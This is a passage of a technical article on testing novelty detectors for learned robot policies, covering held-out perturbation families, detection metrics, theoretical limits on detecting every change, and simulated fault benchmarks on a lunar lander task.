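# Testing robot novelty detectors on held-out perturbations as a stand-in for unknown unknowns

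## The problem of testing for conditions nobody has thought of

A novelty detector is a program that monitors a robot at work and raises an alarm when conditions stray too far from the ones its makers planned for. Engineers add one because many robots now run on a learned policy, a program that takes in sensor readings and returns the next movement. The policy learns by copying human demonstrations (imitation learning) or by trial and error with a reward for success (reinforcement learning). Either way, it returns a movement for any input, including inputs unlike anything in its training, and the output doesn't show whether the input was unfamiliar. Haider, Roscher and colleagues (2024), in *Can you trust your Agent?*, describe this as failing silently.

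Developers of a novelty detector want to know how often it will catch failures that nobody foresaw, but every test they run uses conditions that somebody chose. They usually work around this by setting aside whole kinds of disturbance while building the detector and using them only in the final test. Whether this measures the detector's ability to catch unforeseen failures depends partly on arithmetic and partly on what "unknown" means.

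### From policy to alarm

Haider and colleagues use a simulated arm with seven joints and a two-fingered gripper, which must pick up a box from a table and carry it to a marked spot. At each time step, the policy receives 25 numbers describing the position and motion of the gripper and box and the location of the goal, and it returns a small displacement of the gripper. Training varies where the box starts and where it must go, but not the box's weight or the friction in the joints. Under these conditions, the policy succeeds about 99% of the time. The researchers then freeze the policy and record it performing the task to collect the nominal data.

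The detector learns only from the nominal data. One common design fits a second model that predicts the next reading from the current reading and the movement the policy has commanded. Its score is the difference between the predicted and actual readings. If the box is twenty times heavier than usual, the policy still commands the usual lift and the model predicts that the box will rise at the usual speed. The box rises more slowly, so the score increases. A simpler design makes no prediction and measures how far the current reading is from the nearest nominal one. It is better at detecting a box in an unusual place than one with an unusual weight.

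When the score crosses a threshold, the detector raises an alarm and a fallback takes over. Haider and colleagues' fallback stops the arm, which doesn't help once a box is in the air. In *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, Römer, Kobras and colleagues (2025) mention that a person could instead step in, a safe backup behaviour could start, or the robot's operators could ask an expert to demonstrate the task.

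Developers set the threshold from nominal data because recorded failures are too scarce to show where to separate good scores from bad ones. Römer and colleagues point out that staging failures can endanger the robot and its surroundings, and that a policy can fail in too many ways for anyone to label them all. Haider and colleagues set aside some nominal recordings and place the threshold so that 99% of the time steps in them score below it. One nominal step in a hundred then triggers a false alarm by design, but the chance of a false alarm during a whole run can be much higher. If steps were independent, a run of 50 steps would contain at least one false alarm with probability 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 40%. Neighbouring steps resemble each other, so the real figure is usually lower.

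Another rule uses the highest score from each run. Huang, Cai and colleagues (2026) apply it to surgical robot arms in *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling*. They record N successful runs and sort the runs' highest scores, or peaks, from lowest to highest. The threshold is the peak at position ⌈(N + 1)(1 − α)⌉, where α is the false alarm rate they will accept and the brackets mean rounding up. With 19 runs and α at 5%, the position is 20 × 0.95 = 19, so the threshold is the highest peak. If a new successful run is exchangeable with those 19, meaning that reordering all 20 would change no probabilities, its peak is equally likely to hold any of the 20 places in the ranking. It therefore has a 1 in 20 chance of being the highest and causing a false alarm.

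This method, conformal calibration, bounds only false alarms. Nineteen good runs can't be used to predict how high the score will rise when blood covers the lens. Even the bound on false alarms no longer holds if later successful runs take place under different lighting, because those runs aren't exchangeable with the nineteen.

### Counting hits and false alarms

If the alarm sounds in 15 of 20 disturbed runs and 1 of 20 undisturbed runs, the detection rate is 75% and the false alarm rate is 5%. For the wrist camera on their surgical arms, Huang and colleagues report alarms in 306 of 320 failed runs and 2 of 80 successful runs, a detection rate of 95.6% and a false alarm rate of 2.5%.

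Both rates depend on which runs count as positive. Some researchers count every disturbed run, while others count only the runs that fail. These conventions give different results when a policy succeeds despite a change, which is called a "benign shift". For instance, Haider and colleagues' arm still delivered the box in 82 of 100 runs when the box was twenty times heavier. An alarm in one of those 82 runs is a hit under the first convention and a false alarm under the second. Römer and colleagues designed their detector not to raise an alarm in such cases. It raises one only when the observations look unfamiliar and the policy's proposed actions are also unusually scattered. Under the first convention, this intended lack of an alarm would count as a miss.

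Researchers often compare detectors without fixing a threshold by using the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly picked abnormal case scores higher than a randomly picked normal one. Suppose four abnormal runs have peak scores of 9, 7, 6 and 2, and four normal runs have peak scores of 5, 4, 3 and 1. The abnormal run scores higher in 13 of the 16 possible pairs, so the AUROC is 13/16, or about 0.81. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

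A companion figure, FPR95, is the false alarm rate when the threshold is set low enough to catch at least 95% of the abnormal cases. With only four abnormal runs, 95% means all four, so the threshold has to drop below 2. Three of the four normal runs then also set off the alarm, and the FPR95 is 75%. A single abnormal run that is hard to detect can therefore make the FPR95 very high while the AUROC still looks acceptable. Both figures also require scores from abnormal runs, which a developer doesn't have before deploying a detector against unknown disturbances. FPR95 even uses scores from the disturbances under test to set its threshold.

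### Families and severities

*OOD-RL-Bench* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026), a benchmark for novelty detectors in reinforcement learning, groups test disturbances into "perturbation families" that share a mechanism, such as sensor noise, changed friction or changed lighting. A small program called an injector produces each kind. An injector can add sensor noise to an existing recording, but it has to change the dynamics while the robot is running, because such a change affects where the robot goes and what situations it meets. Severity is the strength of a disturbance within its family. For example, a box may be twice or twenty times as heavy as normal, and a camera image may be slightly dimmed or nearly dark.

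Researchers choose how to group disturbances into families, and even a reasonable grouping can put together disturbances that differ greatly in how easy they are to detect. Huang and colleagues sort twenty failure modes into four categories. One category, sensing and actuation, includes both blood on the lens and an arm whose movements no longer match its commands. When the arm had to pick up a needle in simulation, a detector that saw only the view from a fixed camera caught the blood in 20 of 20 runs and the mismatched movements in 2 of 20.

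The same results show how much a pooled detection rate depends on which disturbances are tested. With that fixed camera, the detector also caught 15 of 20 slipping needles, 12 of 20 dropped ones, 3 of 20 unusual starting positions and none of 20 insecure grasps. Across all six failure modes it caught 52 of 120, or 43%. With the same detector and threshold, testing only the blood, the slips and the drops would have given 78%, and testing only the other three would have given 8%. A detection rate therefore describes how a detector performs on a particular list of disturbances, and no such list exists for unknown ones.

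### Once written down, no longer unknown

For someone about to deploy a robot, an unknown unknown is a harmful condition that the developers did not think of. ISO 21448, a safety standard for road vehicles, has a similar notion, which Haider and colleagues summarise as input conditions that nobody considered at design time but that can lead to harm. Testing for such conditions is difficult because someone must first describe a condition well enough to create it, which makes it a known condition.

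Haider and colleagues acknowledge that, strictly speaking, their disturbances "turn into known unknowns as soon as they are defined". They still use them as stand-ins for unknown unknowns, arguing that training had not included them and that no one can run an evaluation on the truly unknown. The point about evaluation is hard to dispute. The point about training is weaker, because it concerns what the programs were trained on and not what the researchers had in mind. Haider and colleagues recommend that developers first study how unknown events might show up in their task and then design a detector for those types of events. This is sensible engineering, but a team that also draws its test list from the same study will be testing the detector on what it was designed to find.

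*A Unifying Framework for Formal Theories of Novelty* (Boult, Grabowicz and colleagues, 2021) argues more generally that any theory that works by generating novelties must be incomplete, because the worlds it can construct and the transformations it can list form a closed set. This applies directly to an injector, which can produce only what was already implicit in its code. Whether results on the closed set are a useful guide to what lies outside it is an empirical question that this argument doesn't settle.

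Much of the confusion comes from using "unknown" for three different things.

A condition may be unknown in the sense that it is absent from the detector's training data. The heavy box is an example, since no nominal recording contains one. This kind of unknown is easy to arrange, because training only on nominal data makes every disturbance unknown in this sense, including those the developers have discussed at length.

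A condition may have had no influence on the developers' design choices. Developers choose which sensors the detector reads, how its score works, how long a stretch of time it examines and which of several candidate detectors to keep. If they tested ten scores on the heavy box and kept the best, the heavy box influenced the detector even though it was never in the training data.

And a condition may be absent from anyone's list, because nobody has imagined it.

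A held-out family is a kind of disturbance that the developers keep out of every step of building, tuning and choosing the detector. If they do this properly, the family is entirely absent from the data and has little influence on their choices. Limiting that influence takes discipline, since a developer who knows that lighting is the reserved family may unintentionally prefer a score that handles lighting. Having outsiders design the disturbances and keep them secret removes most of that risk. But a held-out family can never be a condition that nobody has thought of, because somebody had to name it in order to hold it out. The test can at most support an argument by analogy that a detector that coped with one kind of change its developers had not prepared it for may also cope with another.

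### A rival definition

Some researchers define unknown unknowns by what the data look like. *Detection of Unknown Unknowns in Autonomous Systems* (Banerjee and Gupta, 2026) starts with the usual definition, situations that development and testing left out, but adds that they are not out-of-distribution. They arise from changes in a system's dynamics that leave the distribution of its data looking normal. An earlier paper from the same group, *Detection of Unknown-Unknowns in Cyber-Physical Systems using Statistical Conformance* (Maity, Banerjee and Gupta, 2023), did not have this restriction. It defined unknown unknowns as operating scenarios that the design and test phase had not accounted for, such as faulty insulin cartridges in an artificial pancreas.

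Papernotes' summary, also titled *Detection of Unknown Unknowns in Autonomous Systems*, sets out the newer definition formally. It treats sensor readings as generated by equations whose coefficients describe how each quantity affects the others. During an unknown unknown, the coefficients drift while the readings keep their usual distribution, whereas during an ordinary anomaly only the distribution shifts.

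For example, suppose a robot arm receives random commands, left or right with equal chance, and moves accordingly one step later. Then a technician crosses two wires, and the arm moves the opposite way. At any single moment, the pair of current command and current motion has exactly the same distribution as before, with each of the four combinations occurring a quarter of the time. A detector that compares single readings with nominal ones will therefore miss the fault, however well it is tuned. Only a detector that compares each command with the motion one step later can find it.

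The definition picks out a real blind spot, but as an account of unknown unknowns it conflates whether anyone foresaw a condition with whether the readings keep their distribution. Frost on a camera in a warehouse where nobody expected frost is unforeseen, yet it looks grossly abnormal. The crossed wires look normal moment by moment, but any electrician could have foreseen them. *Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World* (2016) uses the phrase for the blind spots of a deployed predictive model and names a mismatch between training and test distributions as a common cause. Banerjee and Gupta's definition rules out such a mismatch.

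Whether a condition is "not out-of-distribution" also depends on which distribution is meant. The crossed wires leave the distribution of single readings unchanged but completely alter the distribution of transitions (a reading, a command and the next reading), which is what the prediction-based detector on the box-carrying arm scores. A working robot also does not issue random commands. As Mittag and colleagues stress, a policy helps to generate its own future inputs, because each action changes the state it meets next. An arm that moves the wrong way will often end up, a second later, in places where no nominal run went. Under closed-loop control, then, probably only some changes in the dynamics stay hidden in single readings for long.

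*Adaptive World-Models for Anomaly Recognition (AWARE)* (2026) defines an anomaly as any change in the robot's "dynamics context", regardless of whether people foresaw the change or what the data look like. The dynamics context covers parameters the designers modelled, such as motor characteristics, and effects they did not, such as disturbance forces and unexpected contacts. This definition includes a slightly worn motor even if the robot still works perfectly. It excludes any lighting change that doesn't affect the dynamics, even one that makes the camera images useless to the policy.

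What counts as a fair test depends on the definition of an unknown unknown. If it is a condition the developers did not foresee, a fair test hides its disturbances from the developers and can include anything that might do harm, such as frost or crossed wires. Under Banerjee and Gupta's definition, the test must contain changes in dynamics that leave the distribution of readings intact, and the training data may contain ordinary anomalies. Their eight benchmarks include out-of-distribution anomalies in both the training and test sets, but unknown unknowns only in the test sets. Recordings of a frosted camera could go into such a training set without invalidating the test, but they would rule out frost as a test case if the aim were to test the detector on conditions its developers never considered.

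## Theory: why no detector catches every kind of change

Comparing each command with the next motion exposes the crossed wires, but statistical theory rules out a score that detects every kind of change. A score that is good at detecting one kind is less good at detecting another, and we can't tell from nominal data which kind to favor.

### The best score depends on the abnormality

Let p(x) be the probability density of a reading x in nominal operation, and let q(x) be its density under one particular abnormality. In 1933 Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson proved that, of all detectors with a given false alarm rate, the one that detects this abnormality most often raises an alarm when q(x)/p(x) exceeds a threshold.

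Suppose the developers accept a false alarm rate of 5% and have to decide which readings will set off the alarm. Adding a small patch of readings around x raises the false alarm rate in proportion to p(x) and the detection rate in proportion to q(x). They get the highest detection rate by adding the patches with the highest ratio q(x)/p(x) first, until the false alarm rate reaches 5%.

Because the ratio contains q, the best detector for a heavy box is generally not the best detector for a dimmed lamp. More nominal data improve only the estimate of p, and a worse estimate of p can even make a better detector. Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021) demonstrated this with images in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*. They used the output of an image-generating network as the nominal data, so that they knew the nominal density exactly, and photographs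 of celebrities as the abnormal data. Scoring images by the exact density gave an AUROC of 0.96. Scoring them with a second network, trained only briefly on 40,000 of the first network's images, gave 0.98. The second network underestimated the density of all the images, but it happened to underestimate the density of the celebrity photographs more.

### What a low-density alarm takes for granted

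Many detectors estimate p from nominal data and raise an alarm wherever it is low. This is the Neyman-Pearson rule for a q that has the same value everywhere, because q/p is then highest where p is lowest. *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection* (Le Lan and Dinh, 2020) credits this interpretation to Christopher Bishop. A developer who uses such an alarm is still guessing q, because the alarm implicitly assumes that abnormal readings are spread evenly over all possible readings.

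But whether a distribution is even depends on the units. If a program converts each reading x into z = f(x), where f is smooth and reversible, the density of z is p(x) / |f′(x)|, where p(x) is the density of x and |f′(x)| is the rate at which f stretches the scale around x. The conversion lowers the density where it spreads readings apart and raises it where it squeezes them together.

Suppose an arm lifts boxes by one metre, and its nominal lifts take between 0.5 and about 6.1 seconds, with density 0.4/t at time t. A one-second lift has density 0.4 and a two-second lift has density 0.2, so the slower lift looks more suspicious. If the detector records average speed, 1/t, instead of time, the density is divided by the stretching factor 1/t² and becomes 0.4t. The one-second lift still has density 0.4, but the two-second lift now has 0.8, so the faster lift looks more suspicious. If the detector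 records the logarithm of the time, every nominal lift has density 0.4 and the detector can't rank them. The rankings differ even though all three measurements contain the same information about each lift.

Le Lan and Dinh prove that this problem extends beyond contrived examples. If the nominal density is positive throughout a convex region (one without holes or dents), a reversible change of coordinates can give the readings any continuous pattern of densities that stays above some positive minimum. With two or more variables, such a change can swap the densities of a normal and an abnormal reading while leaving the overall distribution unchanged. Converting all readings to a standard bell curve first therefore doesn't solve the problem.

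The ratio q/p stays the same under a change of coordinates, because the stretching factor divides both densities and cancels. But using the ratio requires, in Le Lan and Dinh's words, "an explicit guess on how the anomalies should be distributed". A robot's developers already make an implicit guess when they choose between joint angles and gripper positions, or between raw camera images and the features that a neural network extracts from them.

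Zhang and colleagues object that a reading which never occurs in nominal operation has zero density in every coordinate system, so no change of coordinates can give it a higher density than a nominal reading. That is correct, but the argument applies only if abnormal readings lie where nominal ones never fall. Le Lan and Dinh reply that even slight Gaussian noise in the sensor gives every reading some positive density. On a robot, both could be right about different faults. A gripper position beyond the arm's reach is impossible in nominal operation, whereas a sensor stuck at an ordinary value returns readings that are each possible on their own.

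### A worked example with two readings

Suppose a detector receives two readings at each moment, x₁ and x₂. In nominal operation they are independent, and each follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Their joint density falls with distance from the centre, so a low-density alarm sounds when the squared distance D² = x₁² + x₂² exceeds a threshold t. In nominal operation this happens with probability e^(−t/2), so setting t to 5.99 gives a false alarm rate of 5%.

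Now let a fault multiply the standard deviation of both readings by s. Every squared distance grows by a factor of s², so the alarm sounds whenever the original squared distance would have exceeded 5.99/s². The detection rate is therefore

e^(−5.99/(2s²)) = 0.05^(1/s²).

If the spread of the noise triples, the chance that a reading sets off the alarm is 0.05^(1/9), or about 72%. If the spread halves, the chance is 0.05⁴, or about 0.0006%, which is roughly 8,000 times lower than when nothing is wrong. A sensor frozen at its average value would never set off the alarm.

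The Neyman-Pearson ratio explains the asymmetry. For this fault,

q/p = (1/s²) · exp[(D²/2)(1 − 1/s²)].

When s is above 1, the ratio rises with D², so an alarm for distant readings is the best possible one at its false alarm rate. When s is below 1, the ratio falls with D², and the best alarm sounds for readings suspiciously close to the centre. An alarm for D² below 0.103 also has a 5% false alarm rate. It catches 1 − 0.95⁴, or about 19%, of readings whose spread has halved, but under 1% of those whose noise has tripled. A developer could hedge by allotting 2.5% of false alarms to each region:

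| Change | Alarm far from the centre | Alarm near the centre | Half the budget on each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise triples | 72% | 0.6% | 67% |
| Spread halves | 0.0006% | 19% | 10% |
| Only the order in time changes | 5% | 5% | 5% |

The hedge is sensible here, since it lowers detection of tripled noise by only five points. But it works only because the developer thought of shrinkage, and it can't detect a change in the order of readings. If a fault keeps each pair of readings intact and changes only when the pair arrives, every value of D² occurs as often as before, so the alarm sounds at its false alarm rate. A sensor delay has this effect as long as it doesn't alter how the robot moves, and detectors have also missed delayed observations in simulated tests.

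Zhang and colleagues use the same pair of normal readings to construct two more changes that the distance score misses. One flips the sign of x₂ whenever the two readings have opposite signs. The other moves each pair to a point on the diagonal, where x₁ equals x₂, at the same distance from the centre. Neither changes a pair's distance from the centre, so all three alarms in the table sound 5% of the time. An alarm for x₁ = x₂ would catch the second change every time with practically no false alarms, because nominal readings almost never match exactly. The first change is much harder to detect. Its q/p is 2 when the signs agree and 0 when they don't, so even the best detector of single pairs catches only 10% of the changed pairs at a 5% false alarm rate.

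Scoring a longer stretch of time helps in some of these cases. Over 50 independent nominal pairs, the average of D² is close to 2, with a standard error of about 0.28. Halving the spread lowers the expected average to 0.5, more than five standard errors below that. A detector that flags low averages would catch this change almost every time, but one that flags only high averages would miss it however long the stretch.

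### Every score has changes it misses

Other scores share the distance score's limitation. Zhang and colleagues prove that for any single-number score there are abnormal distributions that it catches only at the false alarm rate, whatever the threshold. This holds even if the detector knows p perfectly. The proof requires only that, for a non-negligible share of nominal operation, several different readings produce the same score.

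The proof follows the pattern of the sign flip. Suppose some of the readings that share a score become more common and others less common, while their total probability stays fixed. The distribution of readings changes but the distribution of scores doesn't, so the AUROC is 0.5. The same construction applies to a detector that examines a whole stretch of operation, because the stretch can be treated as one long reading.

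Jaziri, Rogmann and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection*, extend the argument by showing that two different abnormalities can also produce the same distribution of scores. This matters for a robot that chooses its fallback according to what has gone wrong. In their image experiments, commonly used scores separated normal from abnormal images well but were much worse at identifying the type of abnormality. The researchers propose recording several statistics instead of one. That narrows the set of changes a detector will miss, but when a few statistics summarise thousands of sensor values, many different readings will still have similar statistics.

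### When nominal data are enough to learn from

Zhang and colleagues hold the score fixed and look for a change that defeats it. *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2022) examines whether an algorithm could learn a good detector from enough nominal examples. "Out-of-distribution detection" is the machine-learning term for this task. The paper begins with a set of possible worlds, each consisting of a nominal distribution, an abnormal distribution and a frequency of abnormal cases. The task is "learnable" if some algorithm, given only nominal examples, approaches the lowest error that its available rules allow, at a rate that holds across every world in the set.

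If the set contains all distributions, the task is not learnable with any collection of rules that disagree on at least one input. The obstacle is overlap, meaning that some readings can occur under both nominal and abnormal conditions. The rule with the fewest errors accepts these readings when abnormal cases are rare, but may reject them when abnormal cases are common. Nominal examples look the same in both cases, so the algorithm produces the same detector, which can't be the best one for both. Fang and colleagues prove that one distribution with overlap is enough to make the task unlearnable for detectors that use the standard neural-network rules and learn from a single nominal class, as the robot detectors here do.

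A detector can fail this demanding standard and still be useful. Normal readings with tripled noise overlap with nominal readings everywhere, yet the alarm in the worked example catches 72% of them. The theorem rules out a guarantee of near-best performance in every world, but most developers don't need a guarantee that strong.

Fang and colleagues prove a second impossibility result for cases where nominal and abnormal readings never overlap. It applies when the detection rules have limited flexibility, meaning a finite VC dimension (the largest number of points the rules can label in every possible way), when for every input at least one rule flags it, and when there is no upper limit on how many inputs a rule may accept. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024) proves similar impossibility results with AUROC instead of error as the measure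 of success, so switching to this threshold-free measure doesn't avoid the problem.

Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, remove the restriction on rules and relax the standard by letting the number of examples needed vary from world to world. Separation alone still isn't enough. Suppose nominal recordings include the values 0.31 and 0.32. These recordings fit both a world where 0.315 is nominal and one where it is the fault. A detector that accepts the gaps between recordings risks missing the fault, while one that rejects them raises false alarms on almost every new reading. If a share α of cases is abnormal, no algorithm can guarantee an error below α(1 − α) in all such worlds. With 10% abnormal cases, that limit is 9%, only slightly below the 10% error of a detector that never raises an alarm.

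Some additional assumptions make it possible to catch every abnormal reading. The most useful is that every abnormal reading lies more than a known distance τ from every nominal one. A detector can then accept whatever lies within τ of a nominal recording. It never accepts an abnormal reading, and its false alarms dwindle as recordings accumulate. This is a version of the nearest-reading detector described earlier. If the nominal readings also stay within a region of known size, a fixed number of recordings is enough for all such worlds. Garov and Chaudhuri prove comparable results for separate distributions when either density is smooth, with a known limit on how abruptly it can change. Assuming only that nominal readings fill a convex region is not enough in two or more dimensions.

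Fang and colleagues show that with neural-network rules, separate distributions become learnable exactly when the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital sensors always meet this condition, but learning can still require an impractical amount of data. Even if each of the 25 numbers that describe the box-carrying arm could take only ten values, there would be 10²⁵ combinations. Nominal recordings are useful only because a working arm visits a tiny fraction of these combinations, and the theorem doesn't measure that fraction.

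### A limited budget of sensitivity

An older result from statistics quantifies the trade-off. A goodness-of-fit test checks whether a batch of observations came from a given distribution, without specifying which other distribution they might have come from. Janssen's *Global Power Functions of Goodness of Fit Tests* (2000) treats each way of departing from the given distribution as a direction. Changes in centre, spread and skew are roughly separate directions, and there are infinitely many others.

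Let α be the false alarm rate and K the largest size of change under consideration. For each separate direction, take the greatest difference between the test's detection rate and α for changes up to size K, and square it. Janssen proves that these squares, added over all directions, can't exceed

α(1 − α)(e^(K²) − 1).

With α at 5% and K at 2, the total is about 2.55. A one-sided test for a single direction would detect a change of this size 64% of the time. A general test can reach a 50% detection rate in at most twelve directions, since each accounts for (0.50 − 0.05)², or about 0.20, of the total. If it spread its sensitivity evenly over 1,000 directions, it could reach at most about 10% in each, compared with a false alarm rate of 5%.

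Janssen derives the inequality for an idealised large-sample problem, then constructs distributions for which it holds at every sample size n, with changes that shrink in proportion to 1/√n. The inequality therefore concerns changes near the limit of what can be detected from n observations. Large, lasting changes are easier to detect. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, which compares the observed share of readings below each value with the expected share, eventually detects any fixed change in the distribution of independent observations, but for small changes it is most sensitive to shifts in the median. A robot that must stop within a second can't wait indefinitely for a detection, and its successive readings are not independent.

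Adapting the test to the data doesn't remove the trade-off. Janssen (2003), in *Which power of goodness of fit tests can really be expected*, concludes that no adaptive test is superior overall. For tests designed to protect against the worst case among d directions, the size of change needed for a given detection rate grows as the fourth root of d, so covering sixteen times as many directions doubles the required size. His advice in the earlier paper is to learn which alternatives a test detects best and to choose one whose strengths suit the application.

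### Real disturbances are not arbitrary

The changes in these proofs are often artificial. Zhang and colleagues defeat a given score by shifting probability only among readings that have the same score, and there is no reason to expect a worn bearing to do that. Real disturbances act through masses, friction, light and electronics. A limit proved for the set of all conceivable distributions does not necessarily hold for the smaller set that physics is likely to produce.

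In the two-reading example, such a restriction could be that every possible fault amplifies the readings, so that s is always above 1. One alarm is then the best possible for all of these faults, even if its developers don't know s or what causes the amplification. It could catch a fault that nobody had imagined, provided that the fault amplified the readings.

The argument depends on that proviso. Developers who rely on it need to know something that is true of all future disturbances, including the unlisted ones, though they don't need a complete list. This might be that abnormal readings keep a certain distance from nominal ones, in Garov and Chaudhuri's terms, or that the changes lie mainly in a few known directions, in Janssen's. Physical plausibility alone guarantees neither. A loose connection that weakens a signal and a busy network that delays it are both ordinary, and the distance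 score can miss both. The reply answers the artificial counterexamples much more convincingly than these ordinary ones.

Some evidence suggests that naturally occurring abnormalities are easier to detect than the worst case. Density models can fail badly on images. Networks trained on photographs of animals and vehicles give higher densities to pictures of house numbers than to photographs like those they were trained on. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to small errors in the models. In their illustration, a million nominal images are equally likely and 10,000 abnormal ones should have probability zero. A model that misplaces 1% of the total probability can rate every abnormal image above every nominal one. Kim, Phee and Yoon (2026), in *Why Does Counterintuitive Likelihood Behavior Rarely Emerge in Tabular Anomaly Detection?*, looked for the same failure in 47 datasets of tabular data,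 where each case is a list of measurements. Density scoring had a mean AUROC of about 0.86, the highest of the 14 methods they compared. No dataset met their criterion for the failure, which requires most of the other methods to do clearly better. Density scoring had an AUROC below 0.5 on one dataset, about yeast, but so did most of the other methods.

Kim and colleagues attribute the difference to the smaller number of variables in tables and the weaker correlations between them. A robot's joint readings also have few variables, but they are more strongly correlated because position, speed and motor current move together. Its camera images have many variables and strong correlations, the two properties that cause trouble. Kim and colleagues also chose each method's settings to maximise its average AUROC over the same 47 datasets, so the abnormal cases influenced the detectors even though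 they were absent from the training data. The results therefore show that one configuration can suit many known abnormalities, but not that it will suit unknown ones.

A better argument starts from the harm. An arm can't drop a box without the box's motion changing, whatever the cause, so there is reason to expect a detector that tracks the box to register drops that nobody foresaw. This argument replaces an assumption about all disturbances with one about how they lead to failure. It still requires the sensors to measure the box's motion correctly and the change to appear early enough for the fallback to help.

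## Simulated faults: what detectors catch and what they miss

In simulation, researchers can add any fault they know how to program, and they know exactly when it begins. In OOD-RL-Bench, Mittag and colleagues tested eight detectors on nine such faults. The detectors caught some faults almost perfectly and barely detected others, and several of the results depend heavily on how they are measured.

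### Earlier benchmarks

Mohammed and Valdenegro-Toro (2021), in *Benchmark for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, changed the gravity in two simple balancing tasks and corrupted the images of the video game Pong. Danesh and Fern (2021), in *Out-of-Distribution Dynamics Detection*, tested four sensor faults and four changes in dynamics in each of seven simulated environments. They avoided faults that made the robot fall or crash at once, because a crash is trivial to detect and they wanted to test whether detectors warn of it beforehand. Averaged over their detectors, the AUROC was between 0.92 and 0.96 for sensor faults, depending on the environment, and between 0.77 and 0.83 for changes in dynamics. The detectors also raised alarms at roughly 10% of normal time steps, which Danesh and Fern considered far too often for practical use.

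The noise in these early tests was independent from one moment to the next, but real errors often persist. In *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning*, Nasvytis, Sandbrink and colleagues (2024) gave the example of a smudge on a camera lens, which distorts every image in the same way. They kept the noise equally strong throughout each run and changed only how closely each error resembled earlier ones. The leading detector at the time was PEDM, a probabilistic ensemble dynamics model that Haider, Roscher and others had introduced in 2023. It scores the error in a one-step prediction, and its average AUROC in the three groups of tests was only 0.51, 0.59 and 0.57. Nasvytis and colleagues built DEXTER, which computes many statistics over a ten-step window, and it beat all the other detectors in 30 of 32 settings.

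### A lander with nine faults

OOD-RL-Bench uses LunarLander, a simple simulation of a spacecraft that has to land on a pad. At each time step the policy receives eight readings: two for position, two for velocity, one each for tilt and rotation speed, and one for each leg to show whether it is touching the ground. It then fires the main engine, the left engine, the right engine or none. Mittag and colleagues trained one policy until it had solved the task, froze it and fitted every detector on the same 30 clean runs of up to 500 steps. They then recorded 20 runs with each fault. The fault always began a third of the way through, which left 334 steps to detect it.

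The eight detectors cover most of the common designs. Their AUROCs below are averages over the nine faults.

| Detector | What its score measures | Average AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| PEDM | Smallest error among several predictions of the next reading, given the current reading and engine command | 0.874 |
| Time-series features | How unusual the statistics of a recent window of readings are | 0.839 |
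| Density estimate | How rare the current reading is in clean runs | 0.730 |
| Ensemble disagreement | How much several prediction models disagree | 0.720 |
| Autoencoder | How badly a network rebuilds a reading after compressing it | 0.705 |
| Mahalanobis distance | Distance from the average clean reading, adjusted for normal spread and correlation | 0.649 |
| Lyapunov divergence | How fast the motion separates from similar clean motion | 0.539 |
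| CUSUM | Running total of deviations from the clean average | 0.495 |

### Faults in the recording and faults in flight

Mittag and colleagues added five of the faults after the flight by altering the readings in a clean recording. This makes the experiment well controlled, because the altered and original recordings differ only in the fault and every detector scores the same data.

Editing a clean recording can't reproduce engine faults or changes in dynamics. If the left engine jammed on, the lander would start to tip, the policy would fire other engines to correct it, and within a few steps the craft would be somewhere the clean run never went. Editing only the engine commands would produce a recording in which the left engine fires continuously and the lander still comes down straight. Mittag and colleagues therefore applied the other four faults during the simulation. For comparison,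 they ran a clean flight from the same random seed, although the two flights drift apart once the fault begins.

Even for sensor faults, altering a recording leaves out the policy's reaction to the fault. The policy in those runs flew on correct readings, and only the detector received the corrupted ones. On a working robot, a broken sensor usually misleads both. Danesh and Fern passed the corrupted readings to their policies, so their robots reacted to them. A policy that steers by old readings may overcorrect and begin to sway, which would give a detector more evidence of the fault. The benchmark's poor results for delayed readings might therefore understate how well detectors would work on a robot whose policy relies on the delayed sensor.

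### Easy faults and hard ones

For each fault, the table shows the detector with the highest AUROC. FPR95 (the false alarm rate at 95% detection) is measured over time steps, not runs. The delay is the average number of steps before that detector's own alarm sounded, counting runs without an alarm as 334 steps.

| Fault | How applied | Best detector | AUROC | FPR95 | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
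| Random noise on all readings | Recording | Time-series features | 0.999 | 0% | 0.1 |
| Readings shuffled in time | Recording | Time-series features | 0.999 | 0% | 0.0 |
| Readings randomly set to zero | Recording | Time-series features | 0.998 | 0% | 0.9 |
| Readings shifted and more variable | Recording | Density estimate | 0.997 | 0.6% | 0.0 |
| All motion scaled up | In flight | PEDM | 0.927 | 17% | 297 |
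| Engine sticks on one command | In flight | Density estimate | 0.919 | 51% | 45 |
| Motion scaled up gradually | In flight | PEDM | 0.869 | 49% | 326 |
| Readings delayed | Recording | PEDM | 0.697 | 85% | 323 |
| Motion scaled up only when the main engine fires | In flight | PEDM | 0.636 | 88% | 334 |

These figures are optimistic because they are for the best detector on each fault, chosen after the results were known. Someone preparing for an unknown fault has to choose a detector beforehand, and no detector was best on all nine faults. Choosing a detector using eight faults and testing it on the ninth would be fairer.

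Some detectors do poorly even on the easy faults. *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026) later repeated the tests with ten separately trained lander policies. On shuffled readings, time-series features had an AUROC of 0.940, compared with 0.647 for the density estimate and 0.600 for Mahalanobis distance. Each sensor's values stay normal under this fault, and only their impossible jumps from one step to the next reveal it.

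The stuck-engine result is more encouraging for catching unforeseen faults. The density estimate ranked first, although it contains no model of how engines work. A lander with a stuck engine soon reaches positions and tilts that are rare in clean flight, and the detector responds to those. Mittag and colleagues caution that this measures the consequences of the fault and doesn't identify an engine problem. That is hardly a drawback for a detector meant to catch unforeseen failures. However, the detector has to wait for the consequences, and here the wait averaged 45 steps. The FPR95 of 51% also suggests that many time steps after the fault still look ordinary.

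### Why delays and one-engine faults slip through

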